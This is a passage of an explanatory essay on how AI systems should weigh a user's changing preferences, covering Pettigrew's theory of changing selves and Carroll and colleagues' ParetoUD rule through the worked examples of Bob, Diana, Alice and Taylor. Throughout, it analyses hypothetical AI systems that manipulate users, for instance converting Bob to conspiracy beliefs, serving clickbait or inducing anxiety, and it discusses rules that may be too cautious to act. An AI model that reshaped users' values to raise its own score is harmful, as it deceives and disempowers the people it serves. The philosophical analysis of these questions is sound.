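Breakey's analysis helps with the first obstacle. He distinguishes people who have stopped wanting something from those who are resigned, who still want it but have learned that nothing they do will help. He also describes people who cover up a want by dwelling on the faults of what they can't have, a dislike that tends to vanish once the thing becomes available. The tutoring company could therefore offer Grace a good discussion and see what she does. If she accepts eagerly, her low score for discussions was misleading. If she tries a few and still prefers quizzes, her tastes have probably changed, though this wouldn't show whether she would have approved of the change beforehand.

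*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how language models can disempower their users, uses a rubric to judge from real conversations whether an AI has distorted someone's values. A change of moral position does not count as distortion if the user reflected on the AI's view, integrated it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents their own values. Nor does it count if the AI only helped the user articulate values they already held. Regret about an action is not enough by itself to show distortion, and neither are doubts that come from friends, therapy or a religious community.

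The rubric combines Bruckner's test with parts of Ammann's, and it sensibly avoids treating every change of mind as harm. But it relies heavily on how users describe themselves. After his conversion, Bob would probably say that he had thought hard about the evidence and that his new views were his own. A rater with only the transcript might well record this as genuine learning. The rubric also counts a distortion only if it can be attributed to the AI's influence within the interaction, so it could miss a change that builds up over months. It probably wouldn't flag Grace's case, because no conversation ever pushed her to want less.

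Surveys can show what people think about influence in general. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence its users. Many said they wanted to make their own decisions. Others worried about bias, some about a Western or "white male eurocentric" slant and some about a "woke" one. The researchers classified what people told them, so the remaining 82% may simply not have raised the subject. Some respondents attached conditions to their preferences, such as that an AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". A similar condition on influence would let the trainer nudge Diana if she had asked for it.

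Kanwal and Tran derive a rule directly from meta-preferences. They treat their influence budget as a meta-preference that change should be neither too large nor too fast, and they note that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of life. But a designer who gives everyone the same budget is guessing at people's meta-preferences. Someone who has just started therapy, for example, may want to change a lot, quickly.

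Most of these tests lack a record of what the person wanted before the change. Alice left one in her first request, when she told the assistant which future preference she did not want it to serve. The assistant can show her that request when she asks for fast food. If it has spent the months in between soothing her worries about her health, it should tell her that too.

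## Can the AI weigh all of a person's selves, or act only where they agree?

Under most of the rules so far, one version of a person judges each thing the AI does. That might be the Alice who asked for help with her health or the Alice who wants dinner now. An AI could instead let every version judge everything, then either average their verdicts or act only where they all agree.

### Averaging over a changing life

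Averaging the judgments of a person's different selves makes sense only if those judgments are comparable. According to Carroll and colleagues, John Harsanyi was probably the first economist to study in depth how to assess well-being when tastes change. In 1953 he based his assessment on what people say they prefer, and assumed that their judgments before and after a change are on the same scale. C. C. von Weizsäcker made a similar assumption in 1971. In 2006 the philosopher Krister Bykvist argued that people facing a life-changing decision should consider everyone they could become, and how each one would evaluate the world they ended up in.

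Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, developed this into a full theory of choice. He had spent years deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. As Pettigrew explains in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a later blog post, his answer was to treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. The value of an option a is

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) Σᵢ αₛ,ᵢ Uₛ,ᵢ(s).

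Here s is one way the person's life could go, including how their values would change, and P(s | a) is its probability if they choose a. Uₛ,ᵢ(s) is how highly the person's self at time i in life s rates that life. The weight αₛ,ᵢ is how much that self counts, and the weights add up to 1 within each life.

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can become a conservation officer or a police officer. She now rates conservation at 5 and police work at 3. Conservation would not change her values, but police work would make her more conformist, and she would then rate it at 10. If her present self has weight α and her future self has weight 1 − α, police work scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation scores 5. She should join the police if α is below 5/7, or about 71%.

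Pettigrew averages values but not beliefs. All of a person's selves are trying to believe what is true, so the present self can use the best evidence it has. In Bob's case, this approach would count influenced Bob's enjoyment of conspiracy content but not his confidence in the conspiracies. An AI that averaged the reward functions it had learned from people's feedback would count both, because current techniques don't separate values from beliefs.

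He gives a geometric argument for using an average. If each self's values are a point in space, the weighted averages fill the region between the points. Any compromise outside that region departs from their values more than it needs to, because some point in the region is closer to every self.

L. A. Paul, whose work on transformative experience helped prompt the book, doubts that people can supply the numbers, because someone who can't know what parenthood is like can't know how much their future self will value it. Pettigrew replies that they can assign probabilities to several possible sets of future values. Paul also worries that such a choice would not be authentically the person's own. Carroll and colleagues report that she did not find the theory convincing when she reviewed it in 2022.

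Authenticity matters less when an AI is choosing among its own actions, but not knowing what each self would want is just as much of a problem. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning about each state of mind from people who are already in it. To find out what Bob would want after being influenced to believe conspiracy theories, developers could ask people who already believe them. This works only if different people can share a state of mind closely enough to have the same reward function.

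### Bob's selves, weighted

Suppose both Bobs judge the whole ten-step plan, whichever of them would live through it:

| Plan | Natural Bob's total | Influenced Bob's total |
|---|---|---|
| Never influence | 100 | −1,000 |
| Always influence | −1,000 | 1,000 |

If natural Bob has weight w, never influencing him scores 100w − 1,000(1 − w), and always influencing him scores −1,000w + 1,000(1 − w). The two scores are equal at w = 20/31, or about 0.65. The AI influences Bob unless natural Bob's weight is higher than that, so with equal weights it turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

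The threshold is the same at every horizon. This improves on the current-preference score, under which natural Bob's objection counts for one step however many steps follow. If natural Bob has a fixed weight of 0.7, he is safe whether the horizon is ten steps or ten thousand.

But Diana's table is identical, so her trainer leaves her on the couch if tired Diana also has a weight of 0.7. Developers who want to protect Bob and get Diana moving have to give natural Bob a weight above 0.65 and tired Diana a weight below it. Nothing in either table justifies the difference. The averaging rule lets developers express their judgment about the two cases as weights, but they have to make that judgment some other way.

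### May the AI count selves that it would create?

Unlike the calculation above, Pettigrew's own rule counts only the selves who exist in the life being judged. If the AI leaves Bob alone, influenced Bob never exists, so his −1,000 isn't counted and never influencing Bob scores 100. Always influencing him still scores −1,000w + 1,000(1 − w), where w is now natural Bob's weight in that life. The threshold falls to 0.45, and always influencing him scores higher only when w is below it.

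The result for Bob depends on how much of his life he has already lived. Suppose he will live to 80, has been natural Bob until now, and every year of his life has equal weight. An AI that meets him at 30 turns him into a conspiracy theorist, because he would then have been natural Bob for only 37.5% of his life. An AI that meets him at 40 leaves him alone, because he would have been natural Bob for half of it. It is hard to believe that the case for turning someone into a conspiracy theorist depends on whether he is 30 or 40.

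Counting only actual selves can also lead the AI to do something none of them wants. In the earlier example, the original person and the changed person both want the AI to do nothing. If the self at each step has equal weight, the averages match the current-preference totals, 185 for influence and 50 for leaving the person alone, so the AI influences the person. This couldn't happen if both selves judged both plans with the same weights, because averaging two selves who agree on a ranking preserves that ranking.

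The AI could ignore any self it would create. Only natural Bob would then count, so the rule would become the initial-preference score, which risks lock-in. If the AI does count the selves it creates, it can improve its score by creating ones who are easy to please.

Pettigrew was writing for people who choose their own futures, and for them the problem is less acute. If Aneri joins the police, she becomes a contented officer whose opinion supports her choice, but she chooses knowingly and has to live as that officer. A company whose feed converts Bob also creates a self whose opinion supports what it did, but the company doesn't have to live as him. Developers could give no weight to selves produced by deception or coercion, but they would then need one of the tests of legitimate change from the previous section before they could calculate the average.

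### Putting two selves on one scale

Rescaling influenced Bob's scores can change what the AI does without changing how he ranks the plans, as it can under the current-preference score. Adding the same number to each of his scores can do this too. Suppose developers add 50 to both of his per-step scores. If only actual selves count, natural Bob needs a weight of 0.56 for protection instead of 0.45. If both Bobs judge both plans, the threshold stays at 0.65, because the addition raises influenced Bob's score for each plan by the same amount.

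A simple way to set the scale is to score each self's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. If both Bobs judge both plans, the threshold is then one half. If only actual selves judge, the AI leaves natural Bob alone as long as he has any weight, because a life in which every self gets its favourite plan scores 1, the maximum. For the same reason, an influenced Bob stays influenced and tired Diana stays on the couch.

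Pettigrew rejects this scale. He imagines a man who keeps thinking up more horrible fates. Each new worst outcome scores 0 and raises the other scores, so his score for a lemon ice cream goes up although he likes it no better than before.

His alternative is to have people compare differences. As a police officer, Aneri might judge that her rating of a particular life in the police has risen by as much as eating chocolate ice cream instead of vanilla used to add to it. Two suitable comparisons are enough to put both selves on one scale. Pettigrew thinks people can make them, and for gradual changes that seems plausible. But the person making the comparison has to remember their old values while holding the new ones. In Bob's case, influenced Bob would decide how his ratings compare with those of his earlier self, and he would have the same reason to inflate his own as before.

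### Who sets the weights?

Pettigrew finds few rational limits on how much weight a person gives each of their selves, and the limits he does accept are closer to moral ones. He mostly offers considerations for people to think over, following Derek Parfit's view that we have more reason to care about selves who are more closely connected to us, for example through shared memories, beliefs or values. Equal weights are not obligatory, because they could alienate people from their own decisions.

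Shared values are an awkward basis for weighting a person's selves. Natural Bob and influenced Bob disagree about every plan, so each would give the other little weight. An AI that used natural Bob's weights would protect natural Bob, and one that used influenced Bob's would keep Bob converted. The AI would still have to choose which self sets the weights, and that again means choosing which time's preferences to use.

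The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide something today based on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees, partly because a past self may have made a sacrifice that benefits a later one. If Alice spent a year refusing food she loved and is healthy now because of it, she arguably owes something to the earlier self who went without. This would give her old request some weight even after she has stopped caring about it, though the argument doesn't establish how much.

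The answer also depends on whether the Alice who craves fast food is a separate self. Economists often treat temptation as a brief change of preferences. Pettigrew objects that this leaves out the inner conflict, because someone whose values had changed would act on the new ones without feeling torn. In his view, people who give in to temptation usually keep their values and fail to act on them. If that is what happens to Alice at dinner time, her craving doesn't reflect a separate set of values, and the assistant should give her commitment full weight. If she has instead stopped caring about her health, there are two sets of values to weigh, but the assistant couldn't tell the two cases apart from her order for a burger alone.

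Carroll and colleagues raise another difficulty. People might reset their weights every time they face a decision. Suppose an AI always gives Bob's present self a weight of 0.7. While he is natural, it plans to leave him alone, and to let him recover if his friends convert him. When they do, influenced Bob becomes the present self and gets the 0.7, so the AI drops its plan and keeps him converted. An AI could avoid this by committing to the original weights, which is easier for a machine than for a person. But then the weights chosen on one day would determine how the AI treats Bob for years.

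They also doubt that weights and values are separate. When natural Bob gives conspiracy content −100 even for days when he would enjoy it, he may already have considered how much that enjoyment should count. Giving influenced Bob's opinion its own weight would then count the enjoyment twice.

AI researchers have begun to cite Pettigrew's theory, but mainly to support arguments. Tomašev and colleagues cite it in support of the view that alignment should not freeze people's values. The moving average in their own model covers only a person's past selves, while Pettigrew's rule also includes the selves the person expects to become. At the model's default learning speed, the latest seven steps carry about half the weight in the average.

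### Approval before and after

Developers who don't trust any set of weights could look for agreement among a person's selves instead. In 2022 Pettigrew proposed a test of this kind for nudges, in which people should judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it, because the nudge itself may produce their later approval.

Letting the AI act only where a person's earlier and later selves agree rules out always influencing Bob and nudging tired Diana, because natural Bob and Diana object beforehand. Requiring approval only at the end would have allowed both. The rule also excludes pushing Derek into poetry, because he later finds that he hates it, though requiring approval only at the start would have allowed that.

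Pettigrew's version is a little more permissive than this suggests, because the people judging the nudge use their overall values, which may already give some weight to their other selves. If natural Bob gave influenced Bob's wishes a weight of 0.4, he would approve of his own conversion, since his present values would then have a weight of only 0.6. That is reasonable if he cares that much about his later contentment. But it also means an AI could influence how much Bob defers to the person he might become.

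### Acting only where every self agrees

Carroll and colleagues extend the before-and-after test to plans with many steps and people with many possible selves. Let EU_θ(π) be the total score that a person in state of mind θ would expect from policy π, judging every step by R_θ. The policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ in Θ,

where π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. Every state of mind the person could reach under some policy has a say, including those they would never reach under π.

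Doing nothing always passes, since it is exactly as good as itself. To keep the AI from settling for it unnecessarily, Carroll and colleagues also require the AI to choose a passing policy that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good for every self and better for at least one. They call the combined rule *ParetoUD*.

Each self compares only its own scores for π and π₀, so the rule, unlike an average, needs no common scale. Nobody has to know whether a score of 100 from influenced Bob should count ten times as much as a score of 10 from natural Bob. A self also gains nothing by exaggerating its objection, because an objection of −1 blocks a policy as effectively as one of −1,000.

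These are the results in the paper's examples:

| Case | Who objects to the AI's intervention? | What ParetoUD recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | Natural Bob | Leave him alone |
| Diana | Tired Diana | Leave her on the couch |
| Derek | Derek, once he is an unhappy poet | Leave him alone |
| The clickbait reader | The disillusioned reader | Serve ordinary news |
| The man who misses his water target | Nobody | Make him anxious enough to drink more |
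| Taylor, stuck between two careers | Nobody | Push Taylor into either one |

ParetoUD gives the same result whether Bob starts out natural or influenced, because he can reach both states either way. For natural Bob, any plan that shows him the conspiracy content even once is worse than inaction. An AI following ParetoUD would therefore let Bob recover if he started out as a conspiracy theorist, while an AI following the initial-preference or current-preference score would not.

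In Carroll and colleagues' example of the rule recommending action, Taylor could become a cook or a teacher but can't decide, and the AI could talk Taylor into either. Each future self prefers its own career, but all the selves agree that staying stuck is worst. Both careers pass the rule's test, and neither is better than the other for every self. ParetoUD breaks the tie arbitrarily, so the AI should settle Taylor's career but has no reason to pick one over the other. Carroll and colleagues suggest that later work could use methods from voting theory to share the benefits fairly among the selves, though some of those methods would bring back the problem of comparing the selves.

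### Too cautious

In four of the six cases, the AI does nothing, if serving ordinary news counts as doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction may be the only policy that passes in many domains, but they argue that developers should reconsider whether to build a system that can't do anything unambiguously good for its users.

Requiring all of a person's selves to agree makes sense for a feed that can keep its readers only by changing them. It is less convincing for a tutor. A student who finds history boring would veto the lessons that would have made her love it, and the same standard would rule out opening a school.

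The requirement also becomes stricter as an AI becomes more persuasive. Suppose the AI could turn Taylor into a contented drifter who would rather be stuck than have either career. Even if the AI has no plan to do so, the drifter is reachable and therefore has a veto, so neither career passes any more. A real assistant that talks with someone every day could probably lead them to many states of mind, and one extreme self among them would be enough to block even a harmless action like booking a table. Adding selves also weakens the second condition, because a better policy has to satisfy more of them before it can displace a worse one.

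Developers could limit the vote to selves who would exist either under the policy or under inaction. The drifter would then lose his veto, while natural Bob would keep his. But the rule would no longer guarantee that no possible self is worse off than under inaction, which was what made it attractive. The change also wouldn't resolve the history student's case, because her objection comes from who she is now.

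### Not cautious enough

The man who misses his water target shows the opposite weakness. Making him anxious lowers his own score for each day from −1 to −5, but ParetoUD still recommends it because every version of him would rather drink two units of water than one. The anxiety lowers the anxious self's score for every plan by the same amount, so it doesn't affect how that self ranks the AI's plan against inaction, and none of his selves compares being anxious with being the man he was before.

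Clickbait can get through in the same way. In Carroll and colleagues' version, the disillusioned reader prefers news and so vetoes clickbait. With the numbers used earlier to illustrate short horizons, the disillusioned reader no longer cares about anything in the feed and so doesn't veto clickbait, while the trusting reader slightly prefers it. ParetoUD then selects clickbait because it is better for one self and no worse for the other, even though the reader's score falls from 10 to 4.

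Both problems arise because the rule doesn't compare selves. This avoids disputes about scales and weights, but it also lets the AI make someone miserable or apathetic without any self counting that as a loss. If people could also score changes in their state of mind, the original man could object to becoming anxious, but every reachable self would have more grounds for a veto.

What counts as inaction matters here too. If the feed serves clickbait by default, then serving news is the intervention, and the trusting reader blocks it because they prefer clickbait.

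The same is true of Alice's dinner. If the assistant does nothing, it orders no fast food, and her earlier self would veto any change to that. But suppose she has a standing order for a burger every Friday, and the assistant could cancel it. Then the burger comes if the assistant does nothing, and the Alice who wants it can veto the cancellation.
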